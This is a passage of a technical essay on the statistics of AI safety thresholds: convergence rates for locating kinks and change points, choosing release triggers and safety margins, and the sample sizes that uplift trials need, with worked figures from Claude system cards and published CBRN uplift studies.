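"Eventually" can mean a very large sample, because the switching level falls slowly. It is 0.46 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 1,000, and it does not reach 0.1 until n is a million. Suppose the falling line continues to 0.55 and then jumps by 0.1 to the rising line. With 100,000 measurements, the switching level is 0.147, which is still larger than the jump, so the method almost always forces the lines to meet. This puts the break near 0.51, an error of about 4 points, while least squares with a free jump has an average error below 0.1 points.

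Chen's last theorem makes this general. Near any kink there are worlds with small jumps in which the switching method does worse than n^(-1/3). A remark at the end of the proof gives a stronger result, that the method's worst-case error shrinks more slowly than n^(-γ) for every γ between 1/6 and 1/3. At a rate of n^(-1/6), halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Plain least squares has a better worst-case guarantee than the switching method, although it is slower at every pure kink.

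Chen also ran a small simulation, with noise σ = 0.5, sample sizes from 100 to 2,000 and 1,000 repetitions at each. When the true curve was the kink |x − ½|, the switching method had a smaller average error than least squares, especially at the larger sample sizes. When the true curve had a jump, the two methods performed about equally well, and at n = 2,000 their estimates were identical in all 1,000 runs. But the simulation favored the switching method because neither curve had the kind of small jump that makes it perform badly. The jump tested was at least 0.5 (Chen's two descriptions of its size differ), which is above the switching level at every sample size used.

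### Whether the worst case matters

Chen doubts that the n^(-1/3) rate describes the practical difficulty of the problem. That rate comes from jumps that shrink towards zero as n grows, but a modeller who writes down a line with one break probably means that the height and the slope each either stay the same or change noticeably. If the class contains only curves whose changes in height and slope are each either exactly zero or at least δ, the worst-case rate near a kink is n^(-1/2) again, and the switching method is no longer super-efficient. Chen adds that a single worst-case rate may be a poor summary when some parts of the class are much easier than others.

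Boysen and Munk (2008), in *Jump estimation in inverse regression*, similarly criticize worst-case results over large classes. For example, the error in recovering a signal blurred by a bell-shaped kernel can in theory shrink as slowly as a power of 1/log n, yet astrophysicists and others recover such signals with satisfactory results. Boysen and Munk conclude that more restrictive models are often both possible and necessary.

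This is a fair point about everyday data analysis, but a safety guarantee needs an error bound that holds uniformly over every world the developer has not ruled out. A developer who announces that a capability threshold lies within 3 points of a trigger is making a claim about the sample in hand, and that claim has to hold whichever of those worlds is the real one. A pointwise rate cannot support it, because the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on the unknown truth.

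Chen's restricted class gives a uniform bound at the faster rate, but to rely on it the developer needs reason to believe that there is no small jump. The data provide only weak evidence of this. In the earlier example, with 1,000 measurements and σ = 0.5, the best possible test between a jump of 0.1 at 0.55 and a pure kink at 0.50 gives the wrong answer 34% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 16,000 measurements. The developer therefore has to argue for continuity mostly from knowledge of the mechanism. A jump would be surprising if harm grows gradually with ability, but a small one is quite plausible if a tool or a safeguard switches on at a certain level of ability.

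### Kinks in curves of unknown shape

Straight lines are a strong assumption. A curve relating scores to harm could bend in many ways on either side of its kink, and statisticians have disagreed about how much harder this makes it to locate the kink.

Goldenshluger, Tsybakov and Zeevi (2006), in *Optimal change-point estimation from indirect observations*, derive a rate of n^(-2/5) for locating a kink, a point where a curve's slope jumps. They assume that the slope is Lipschitz elsewhere, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance travelled. Raimondo (1998), in *Minimax estimation of sharp change points*, had wrongly given n^(-1/3) as the best possible rate for curves whose slope jumps once and varies continuously elsewhere, with a limit on how abruptly it can vary. Goldenshluger, Tsybakov and Zeevi credit a referee with noticing that his lower bound "is not correct".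 Raimondo later agreed, and Cheng and Raimondo (2007), in *Kernel methods for optimal change-points estimation in derivatives*, say that his earlier estimator converges more slowly than the optimal rate.

The two-point method shows where the new exponent comes from. Moving the kink by Δ opens a gap of order Δ between the two curves, as it does for straight lines. A curve of unknown shape cannot jump back, but it can bend back gradually. Closing a gap of Δ over a width w takes a change of slope of order Δ/w, and fitting that change into the same width takes a curvature of order Δ/w². If the curvature has a fixed limit, w must be at least of order √Δ. The squared difference is then of order Δ² over a width of order √Δ, so

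I ~ Δ² × Δ^(1/2) = Δ^(5/2),

and the rate is n^(-2/5). Halving the error takes about 5.7 times the data.

A smoother curve needs a wider interval to bend back. If the curve has s bounded derivatives away from the kink, the width is of order Δ^(1/s), I is of order Δ^(2+1/s), and the rate becomes n^(-s/(2s+1)). Cheng and Raimondo give this rate for s ≥ 2. It is n^(-3/7) for s = 3, and it approaches the n^(-1/2) rate for joined straight lines as s grows. Setting s = 1 gives n^(-1/3), but then there is no limit on how abruptly the slope may change. The curves in the cut-off problem were nearly as unrestricted, because their slopes only had to be continuous.

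Cheng and Raimondo's method estimates the curve's third derivative, smoothed over a width h. The estimate has a peak on one side of the kink and a trough on the other, and it crosses zero at the kink. The peak and trough locate the kink to within about h, and the zero crossing between them narrows this to about h^s. With s = 2 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

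All of this assumes a kink of fixed size. Goldenshluger and colleagues prove that if the change of slope is too small, no method's worst-case error in locating it shrinks as n grows. For curves in the n^(-2/5) case, the limit below which this happens is of order (log(n)/n)^(1/5). Increasing n from 1,000 measurements to 100,000 lowers that limit only to about 44% of its earlier value.

Correlated errors can slow the rate further. Wishart (2011), in *Minimax lower bound for kink location estimators in a nonparametric regression model*, studies evenly spaced measurements with long-memory errors, meaning that the correlation between errors k steps apart fades only as k^(-α), for some α between 0 and 1. The worst-case error in the estimated break location cannot shrink faster than n^(-αs/(2s+α)). At α = 1, this is the rate for independent errors. With s = 2 and α = ½, it is n^(-2/9), and halving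 the location error at that rate takes about 23 times the data.

Drawing the test points at random can undo this damage. *Kink estimation in stochastic regression with dependent errors and predictors* (Wishart and Kulik, 2010) shows that a kink estimator keeps the rate n^(-s/(2s+1)) under long-memory errors if the test points are independent random draws, s is at least 3, and only the slope jumps at the kink, with the higher derivatives matching on both sides. This works because random drawing scatters measurements with related errors across the scale instead of leaving them side by side. If the test points themselves have a long memory, the rate can slow down again.

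In AI evaluations, testing models in random order helps with some kinds of correlated error but not others. If a grader's standards drift during the project, random order spreads the drift over all scores. But if models with similar scores share an error because they come from the same family, the error stays in that part of the scale whatever the order of testing.

The version closest to a danger threshold is a curve that is flat at zero and then rises. Hušková, Neumeyer and Selk (2026), in *Analysis of gradual changes in nonparametric regression*, estimate where the curve leaves zero without assuming a shape for the rest of it. Their simplest method counts outcomes above a candidate score as zero, averages over all cases, and finds the score at which this average rises above a small tolerance. It requires only that the curve be positive after the change. If the curve leaves zero with a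 kink, the method's rate is n^(-1/4), apart from slowly varying factors. Four other methods, with different assumptions, have rates from n^(-1/3) down to n^(-1/8). These are the rates proved for these methods, and better methods may exist. If the curve leaves zero smoothly, like a parabola, the best of the five rates drops to n^(-1/5).

At ordinary sample sizes the estimates also tend to be too high, because the curve has to rise some distance from zero before the change is visible above the noise. In one simulation with 400 observations and noise of 0.2, the curve left zero at 0.40 with a slope of 0.5, and the simplest method gave a median estimate of 0.68. A bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by rerunning the method on simulated data, reduced this to 0.56. With a slope of 2, the median was 0.47 before the correction and 0.43 after it. A tester who already knew that the curve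 was zero up to the threshold and rose in a straight line from there could expect an average error of about 4 points in the harder case, where the slope is 0.5. Overestimating is the worse error for a safety trigger, because it leaves a range of scores in which harm has already begun but nobody has to act.

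## A release rule chosen to maximise expected payoff

A developer may care less about where a curve crosses or bends than about what follows from the choice of trigger. The payoff of a trigger is the benefit minus the harm that it leads to, and its excess loss is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible trigger. It is tempting to think that n^(-1/3) applies only when the payoff is not smooth. Whether that is right depends on what "smooth" describes, and it can describe any of the following:

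- the payoff from one past case, as the trigger moves along the scale
- the expected payoff over all cases, near its peak
- the cost of putting the trigger in the wrong place

A simple release rule shows how the first two can differ. A developer has n past models, each with a score between 0 and 1 and a net payoff Y, in millions of dollars, from a limited trial release. Holding a model back yields nothing. Scores are evenly spread, the average payoff from releasing a model with score x is τ(x) = 5 − 10x, and individual payoffs vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5. If the developer releases every model that scores below the trigger t, the expected payoff per model is

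W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ τ(x) dx = 5t − 5t².

This peaks at t = 0.50, where it is worth $1.25 million, and a trigger that is off by δ loses 5δ².

As the trigger moves up the scale, the payoff for a single past model stays at 0 until the trigger passes that model's score, then jumps to Y. The expected payoff W is a smooth parabola because it averages over steps at many different scores. The rate depends on both the jumps in individual payoffs and the smoothness of their average.

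### Signal against noise

The comparison that gave n^(-1/3) for the fewest-errors method extends to payoffs. The signal is now the true disadvantage of a rival trigger at distance δ from the best one, which near the peak is cδ^κ for some constants c and κ. A rounded peak such as a parabola has κ = 2, and a sharp peak like the top of a tent has κ = 1. (This κ is one higher than the κ used for two overlapping groups, because expected payoff adds up the gap between benefit and harm.)

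With step payoffs, the noise again comes only from the models scoring between the two triggers. It is √(vδ/n), where v is the density of scores near the peak times the mean squared payoff there, and the balance becomes

cδ^κ ≲ √(vδ/n), and therefore δ ≲ (v/(c²n))^(1/(2κ−1)).

A rounded peak gives n^(-1/3) and a sharp one gives n^(-1). The excess loss is of order δ^κ, or n^(-κ/(2κ−1)).

Suppose instead that each model's payoff changes gradually as the trigger moves. Moving the trigger by δ then changes every model's payoff by an amount of order δ, and the noise in the average change is of order δ/√n. If the expected payoff has a rounded peak, it falls by order δ² at a distance δ from that peak. Setting δ² equal to δ/√n gives a location error of order n^(-1/2).

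| Payoff from one observation | Peak of expected payoff | Location error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Rounded | n^(-1/3) | n^(-2/3) |
| Step | Sharp | n^(-1) | n^(-1) |
| Gradual | Rounded | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1) |

A sharp peak arises when the average payoff from release jumps from positive to negative at some score. If it jumped from +2.5 to −2.5 at 0.50 in the example, the balance would give a location error of about half a point on a 0–100 scale with n = 1,000. Gradual payoffs rarely produce a sharp peak, because many observations would need a corner at exactly the same trigger.

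The lecture notes *Rates of convergence of M-estimators* derive all three location rates from the same balance. The argument above compares the best trigger with only one rival, but there are infinitely many. To account for the rest, the notes sort the rivals into shells, each twice as far from the peak as the one before. With a rounded peak, the signal quadruples from one shell to the next, while the noise from step payoffs grows only by a factor of √2. The chance that a rival in a distant shell wins therefore shrinks fast enough that the total over all distant shells is very small.

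Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, went beyond the rate and found the distribution of the error. Their argument magnifies the sample payoff curve around its true peak, stretching the trigger scale by n^(1/3) and the payoff differences by n^(2/3). Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, write the result as two terms. At trigger t* + s n^(-1/3), where t* is the best trigger, the magnified payoff difference is approximately

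−½Hs² + √v B(s),

where H is the curvature of W at its peak and B is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, running outwards from zero in both directions. The cube root is the only scale that keeps both terms. At distance n^(-a) the signal is of order n^(-2a) and the noise of order n^(-(1+a)/2), and these match only when a = 1/3. The estimated trigger is where this parabola with noise reaches its maximum, and its error follows Chernoff's distribution, as it did for the cut-off with the fewest errors. That cut-off is in fact a special case, with Y = +1 for a harmless model and −1 for a dangerous one. The worst-case limit of n^(-1/3) therefore carries over to any class of payoffs that includes that problem.

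The theorem requires a single best trigger in the interior of the scale and an expected payoff with nonzero curvature at that trigger. A smooth expected payoff is therefore one of the conditions for the cube-root rate, so it gives no reason to expect a faster one.

### Sharp and phased release

The same developer could give partial access to some models instead of releasing each one to everyone or nobody. Suppose that the share of people with access falls linearly from 100% for models 20 points below the trigger to 0% for models 20 points above it, and that a model's payoff is proportional to that share. As the trigger moves up, each past model's payoff now changes gradually from 0 to Y over 40 points. The expected payoff still peaks at 0.50, with the same curvature.

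Under the phased rule, the sample payoff is highest when the models within 20 points of the trigger have an average payoff of zero. About 0.4n models lie in that window, so their average payoff has a standard deviation of about 8.1/√n. Dividing this by 10, the slope of τ, gives a standard deviation of 0.81/√n for the trigger. Under the sharp rule, the constants cancel, so the error is n^(-1/3) times a variable with Chernoff's distribution. The table gives large-sample approximations, with errors in points on a 0–100 scale and losses per model.

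| Past models n | Sharp: average error | Sharp: excess loss | Phased: average error | Phased: excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | $61,000 | 6.5 | $33,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | $13,000 | 2.0 | $3,300 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | $2,800 | 0.6 | $330 |

The phased trigger is easier to find, but the last column compares it only with the best phased rule. Even the best phased rule earns $67,000 less per model than the best sharp rule, because it gives partial access to some harmful models and restricts some beneficial ones. A developer who phased releases only to make the trigger easier to learn would lose more than they gained at every sample size in the table.

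A developer can search with the phased rule and then apply the trigger sharply. Crippa (2024), in *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design*, studies this method for policies such as job training, where an official treats everyone above some value of an index. In the release example, it would cut the excess loss at n = 1,000 from $13,000 to $3,300 without the $67,000 penalty. The saving is this large only because τ is a straight line. If τ is curved, the cases on the two sides of the window no longer balance at the right place, and the window has to shrink as n grows. When W has three continuous derivatives, Crippa obtains a location error of n^(-2/5) and an excess loss of n^(-4/5), compared with n^(-1/3) and n^(-2/3) for the sharp search. More derivatives bring the location rate closer to n^(-1/2).

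The smoothed search's faster rate does not guarantee a better trigger. In one of Crippa's two numerical models, the large-sample formulas give the smoothed search less than half the expected loss of the sharp one at n = 500. The other model has noisier outcomes, a flatter crossing and more curvature. In that model, the smoothed search's expected loss is about 10% higher at n = 500, about the same at 1,000 and lower from 2,000. Crippa also applied both methods to data from a job-training experiment, where the rule from the sharp search would treat 83% of unemployed workers and the rule from the smoothed search 79%.

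One of Crippa's conditions is that, at every score, some cases received the treatment and others did not, as in a randomised experiment. An AI developer who has always withheld high-scoring models does not meet this condition, and has no data on the payoffs from release in the part of the scale where the trigger matters most. Randomly releasing half of the models at every score would satisfy the condition, but the location error would be 26% larger than if all n had been released, and few people would want such an experiment near a dangerous-capability threshold.

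### How flat the peak can be

Crippa's n^(-2/3) rate holds only if the curvature at the peak stays above some fixed level. Over broader classes of worlds, the best worst-case rate for excess loss is n^(-1/2), as it was when two distant cut-offs had nearly equal error rates. A plateau in the expected payoff also leads to this slower rate. For example, the average payoff from release might be positive below a score of 0.40, negative above 0.60, and either +ε or −ε in between, with ε of order n^(-1/2). The data then cannot reliably show which end is the better trigger, but choosing the wrong one lowers the expected payoff by only 0.2ε.

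Economists meet the same difficulty when they set prices from samples. A buyer purchases only if the price is no higher than the item's value to them, so the revenue from one past buyer rises with the price up to that value, then drops to zero. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who knows the values of n past buyers. If some finite price is best, the gap between the seller's expected revenue and the maximum can be made to shrink at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(-1/2), and no method does better for every distribution of values. When values are bounded, the gap for any one distribution shrinks faster than n^(-1/2), but no single faster rate holds for all of them. One would expect this if revenue peaks can be arbitrarily flat, since the exponent κ/(2κ−1) approaches ½ as κ grows.

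If buyers' values fall on a discrete grid, such as whole cents, the gap can shrink almost exponentially in n. Earlier worst-case bounds also used discrete distributions, with only two possible values, but they used a different distribution for each n, like Chen's shrinking jumps.

The benchmark and the assumed shape of the distribution also matter. *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos, 2026) compares a single price with charging every buyer their full value. It assumes a monotone hazard rate, meaning that the chance of losing a remaining buyer through a small price increase never falls as the price rises. The best rule is then to charge the average of the sampled values, which guarantees a share (n/(n+1))^(n+1) of the benchmark revenue. This share is 25% with one sample and 35% with ten, and it approaches 36.8% with a shortfall of order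 1/n. Each sale is still a step function of the price, but the optimal price is an ordinary average and the target is a revenue guarantee, so there is no need to search for a peak.

### The kink in the value of the best decision

At each score the developer can release or hold, and the value of the better choice is

V(x) = max(τ(x), 0).

In the example, V falls in a straight line from 5 to zero at x = 0.50 and stays at zero after that, so it has a kink at the best trigger. The rates for locating a kink in a two-piece line do not apply, because trial releases measure τ, which passes straight through zero. The kink appears only when we take the maximum of τ and zero. W has no corner at the best trigger either, because its slope is the density of scores times τ, which passes smoothly through zero there.

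Estimating V at a given score is a separate problem from finding the kink. If a model's true average payoff from release is θ, the obvious estimate of V = max(θ, 0) is the average payoff over n independent trial deployments of that model, or zero if that average is negative. The error in this estimate is never larger than the error in the average, so the rate is n^(-1/2) even at the kink, where n now counts trial deployments. However, the estimate is biased at the kink. With 100 trials, a standard deviation of $5 million per trial and θ = 0, it overstates V by $0.2 million on average, because negative averages are replaced with zero.

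The usual theory of optimal estimation requires a target that changes smoothly with the distribution, which rules out V at θ = 0. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, prove lower bounds without that requirement. In this case the worst-case mean squared error over all θ between −d and d is at least

1 / (n/σ² + 4π²/d²)

for normal observations with standard deviation σ. With n = 100, σ = 5 and d = 5, no method can guarantee a root mean squared error below $0.42 million, while the simple estimate guarantees $0.50 million. The kink therefore costs little in this problem. For many other non-smooth quantities, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla note, even the best rate is poorly understood.

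The loss from deciding wrongly near the switch matters more to the developer. A 2026 result gives this loss exactly for a classic stopping problem. A driver passes n parking places in turn and wants to take the last free one, without knowing the probability p that a place is free. The best plan is to wait for the last place if p is above ½, and to take the first free place among the last two if p is between ⅓ and ½. The best plan switches at every p = 1/k, and its probability of success has a kink at each switch.

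*Stopping on the last success with unknown odds* (Paindaveine, 2026) analyses a driver who follows the best plan for the share of free places seen so far. The loss is how much the wrong plan lowers the chance of success, multiplied by the probability that the driver follows it. At a switch, the two plans are equally good, so following the wrong one does no harm. Far from the switch, the wrong plan would do much worse, but the driver almost never follows it. The loss is largest at p = ½ ± 0.376/√n, where it is about 0.085/√n. With 100 places, the driver's chance of success is at most about 0.85 percentage points below the best possible, as long as p is not close to zero. Paindaveine uses Le Cam's two-point method to prove that no rule has a smaller worst-case loss in large samples. For any fixed p away from the switches, the loss falls exponentially with n.

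For one model and one release decision, the expected loss is the same product. If the developer releases whenever the average of n trials is positive, it equals |θ| times the chance that the average has the wrong sign. Its largest value is 0.17σ/√n, which is $85,000 for 100 trials with a standard deviation of $5 million. The excess loss from a trigger shrinks faster, at n^(-2/3) in the rounded case, because a misplaced trigger affects a smaller share of models as n grows.

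### A cost that jumps

So far, a small error in the trigger has caused only a small loss. This can fail if developers build right up to the limit, because the strongest permitted model is then just below the trigger, and that model is dangerous if the trigger is even slightly above the capability threshold. Suppose that a trigger below the threshold loses c in benefits per unit of distance, while a trigger above it causes a fixed loss J.

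An estimate that is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold is then a poor trigger for release. More data brings it closer to the threshold, but it still falls above the threshold half the time, so its expected loss is at least J/2 at any sample size.

The remedy is to place the trigger a margin m below the estimate. As long as J is large, the expected cost is approximately

cm + J × Pr(the estimate is too high by more than m).

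If the error is normal with standard deviation s, and φ is the standard normal density, the cost is lowest where φ(m/s) = cs/J. Solving for m gives

m = s √( 2 ln( J / (√(2π) cs) ) ).

With z = m/s, the total loss is about cs(z + 1/z). When s shrinks as n^(-1/2), the margin and the loss it causes both shrink as √(ln n / n). So the jump adds only a logarithmic factor to the rate, provided the developer uses a margin.

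For example, suppose J is $100 million and each point of unnecessary caution costs $0.1 million. With a standard error of 4 points, the best margin is 12 points. It costs $1.2 million in lost benefits and leaves a 0.12% chance of passing the threshold, for a total expected cost of $1.3 million. Without a margin, the expected cost is about $50 million. Four times as much data halves the standard error, which reduces the best margin to 6.5 points and the total expected cost to $0.7 million. A developer who adds safeguards before being sure that a model has reached a threshold is in effect using such a margin.

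An estimate whose error shrinks as n^(-1/3) needs a margin of order (ln n / n)^(1/3). With the error distribution of the sharp release rule and the same costs, the margin is about 15 points at n = 1,000 and 7 points at n = 10,000.

Choosing m requires knowing how large the errors are, but the standard bootstrap, the most common way to estimate this, fails for cube-root estimates. It redraws n cases from the sample many times and records how much the estimate moves. Cattaneo and colleagues explain that the resampled payoff curves vary around the original sample's curve, which lacks the true curve's smooth parabolic shape at the scale of n^(-1/3). The spread of the resampled triggers is therefore wrong even in very large samples. Their correction replaces the sample's curve with a parabola of the same estimated curvature and keeps the resampled noise.

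A margin based on sampling error also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Feng (2026), in *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing*, examines a seller who may face different buyers in future. A slightly excessive price loses the whole sale, so the seller cuts the estimated price by t as a precaution. If buyers' values, on a scale from 0 to 1, may have moved by an average distance of up to ε, the loss is at most

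2√ε + t + ε/t,

even with unlimited past data. The second term is the revenue that the discount gives up. The third arises because at most a share ε/t of buyers can have moved by more than t. The sum is smallest at t = √ε, where it equals 4√ε.

For ε = 0.0001, the best discount is 0.01 and the bound is 0.04. Under a milder shift, which changes the share of buyers willing to pay any given price by at most ε, the undiscounted price loses at most 0.0002. The discounted price loses at most 0.0102, a bound about fifty times as high.

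## Uplift trials judged against a number fixed in advance

Many tests of AI models only check whether one model falls above or below a number fixed beforehand, without searching for the best trigger. The n^(-1/3) limit does not apply to this easier task. The error shrinks as n^(-1/2), and the sample size needed grows as the inverse square of the model's distance from the fixed number.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with other available tools, so n here is the number of participants. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document of test results released with the model) describes a trial in which PhD-level experts worked on a written virology task, some with the model and others with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that a mean score more than twice the control group's would be an important signal of growing capability. The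 group using Opus 4.5 averaged 1.97 times the control group's score. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.82 and 1.32 times, each against its own control group. The card's text gives no group sizes or intervals for these ratios, so a reader cannot tell whether 1.97 is meaningfully below 2.

### How many participants it takes to tell 1.97 from 2

Dividing one noisy average by another is awkward, so it is easier to work with the difference

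D = (mean score with the model) − 2 × (mean score of the control group),

which is negative on average when the true ratio is below 2. Suppose that each group has m participants, that individual scores have standard deviation σ in both groups, and that the control group's true mean is μ. If the true ratio is 2 − g, then D averages −gμ and has a standard deviation of σ√(5/m). A one-sided test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of detecting the gap if gμ is 3.29 of those standard deviations, which gives

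m = 3.29² × 5σ² / (gμ)² ≈ 54σ² / (gμ)².

Halving the gap to the line therefore quadruples the number of participants.

The calculation uses μ = 0.34, the control mean implied by Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 and its ratio of 1.97. It uses σ = 0.13 from a different trial, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with it. The description of the trial does not define the ±, and the calculation treats it as the standard deviation of individual scores. If it is a 95% interval for the mean, σ is about 0.17 and every number in the table rises by about 70%.

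| True ratio | Gap to 2× | Participants per group, 80% power | Participants per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 32 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 113 | 198 |
| 1.97 | 0.03 | 5,000 | 8,800 |

Power is the chance that the trial shows the ratio is below 2 when its true value is the one in the first column. The calculation uses a normal approximation, so the smallest entries should be slightly larger. A trial of ordinary size can show that the ratio is below 2 for a model that gives no uplift, but Anthropic would need about 17,600 PhD-level experts to show this for a model with a true ratio of 1.97.

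Le Cam's two-point method shows that a better analysis would not help. It compares two possible pairs of true means, 0.668 and 0.339 (a ratio of 1.97) and 0.670 and 0.335 (a ratio of exactly 2). If scores are normally distributed with σ = 0.13, the best possible rule for telling these pairs apart is wrong 48% of the time with ten people per group. Reducing that error rate to 5% takes 8,800 people per group.

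Assigning two people to the control group for each person with the model would cut the total number of participants needed by 10%, compared with equal groups. With equal groups, the control group contributes four fifths of the variance in D, because its average counts double.

### When the line and the scores move

In the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the mean score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its account of the trial does not explain the difference. If the control group's mean stayed at 0.339, the revision lowers the ratio from 1.97 to 1.80, a change almost six times as large as the original gap to the line. Participants also had different amounts of time in each trial, with two days for Opus 4, four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Separate control groups help with this, but a ratio can still depend on how much time both groups had.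 Such differences are part of the bias floor, which more participants would not lower.

Anthropic also changed the threshold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, it had registered a second signal, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, and had warned that it might revise both thresholds. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the figure to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in practice, and the new statement of the threshold leaves out the 2× ratio. The change lets models improve further before the signal appears. It didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but the simple statistics of testing against a fixed threshold apply only if the threshold isn't revised.

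A ratio can also be a poor choice of scale. In the Opus 4 trial that supplied σ, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8× acceptable and one of 5× or more a significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so a perfect score with the model would have been only four times as high. If the 5× threshold meant a ratio of mean scores, no model could have reached it in that trial.

### Why constants matter more than the rate

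The Opus 4 trial had 8 to 10 people per group and gave a ratio of 2.53. With nine per group and σ = 0.13, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 3.4. Fieller's method, which is exact for normally distributed scores with equal spread, gives 1.8 to 4.1. The upper limit is the one that matters for safety, and the approximation puts it too low because it treats the error in the ratio as symmetric, whereas a small error in the control mean can raise the ratio a lot.

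Small samples are a bigger problem when the outcome is success or failure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with the leading models and the internet (77 people) or with the internet alone (76). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which four people with the models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

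With only nine successes in total, the conclusion can depend on how the interval is calculated. The simplest normal approximation gives an interval from −0.22 to 1.80, which includes impossible negative ratios and appears to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues used a score method, which tests each candidate ratio against the data. Its upper limit is 2.62, so a doubling remains possible.

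They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. Forecasters they surveyed expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

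One remedy is to use more outcomes per person. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model fitted after the trial. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. If the estimate's uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%.

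Five tasks for 153 people give 765 outcomes, but these are clustered because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the others. The model allows for this by giving each participant an individual level of skill. As a rule of thumb, k outcomes per person with correlation ρ between them carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 765 outcomes carry as much information as about 350 independent ones. At the same correlation, 100 test items in ten groups of ten, each group sharing a scenario, would be equivalent to about 27.

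Other errors would remain in a trial of any size. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of worst-case risk, because more experienced users might get more from the same models. Two fifths of the people with model access never uploaded an image for analysis. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

### A larger trial with a stricter rule

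Amazon's study had many more participants. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model with 527 teams of non-experts (their table of group sizes adds up to 531). The teams wrote plans in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 teams:

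- Group A worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.
- Group B worked without the model for one day.
- Group C worked with the model for one day.

This design estimates generative uplift by comparing group C with the first-day work of groups A and B, and revisionist uplift by comparing group A's second day with its first. Experts who did not know which plans had model assistance graded each plan four to six times. The analysis averaged each plan's grades, so n was the number of plans, not the number of grades.

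Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if both estimates pass two tests on at least one metric. The improvement has to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and it has to be at least 10% of the metric's range. Only the radiological domain met this criterion, although experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four domains. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational ratings of revised plans but not the technical ratings. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

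A domain that fails this rule could still have uplift above 10%. The significance test compares the effect with zero, while the 10% line applies to the estimate, so an effect of exactly 10% would fall short of the line half the time at any sample size. The Bonferroni correction makes the rule stricter still. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the range and that the correction covers 25 comparisons. With the chemical domain's group sizes, an estimate of generative uplift then has to exceed about 11% to be significant. A true effect of 10% would pass on any one metric about 37% of the time, and it would also have to pass the revisionist test. (Having many metrics gives the model more chances to fail the safety check, which offsets some of this.)

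The revisionist estimate combines the model's effect with whatever the teams would have gained from a second day of work, because no group revised its plans without the model. Recruiting more teams would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two.

### Planning for 95% power and testing for equivalence

In a safety trial, missing a real effect is a worse mistake than reporting a false one, whereas the reverse holds in most behavioural research. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that researchers choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it at the 5% level. This takes 75% more participants than the more usual 80% power. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's, can hide real risks, and recommend reporting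 results both with and without them.

Their example of an uplift worth detecting is a ratio of 5. That suits tasks people rarely manage unaided, but the ratio cannot reach 5 on any test where the control group scores above 20%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model gives people an ability they did not have before, but in a small trial it could easily be luck. At the 6.6% success rate of Hong's control group, ten people working without a model would all fail about half the time.

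Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for results that are not significant. An ordinary test assumes that the model has no effect unless the data contradict this. Small trials seldom provide enough data to do so, so a developer who treats "no significant difference" as reassurance has a reason to keep trials small. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is outside some acceptable range, and the tester can claim safety only if the data contradict this. The standard version uses a one-sided test for each end of the range, but only the upper end matters for uplift.

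The test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for Hong's main outcome when the upper limit is set at a doubling. The group with the models did slightly worse than the control group, yet the trial narrowly fails to rule out a doubling at the 5% level. If the models made no difference, a trial would need roughly 700 people per group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling.

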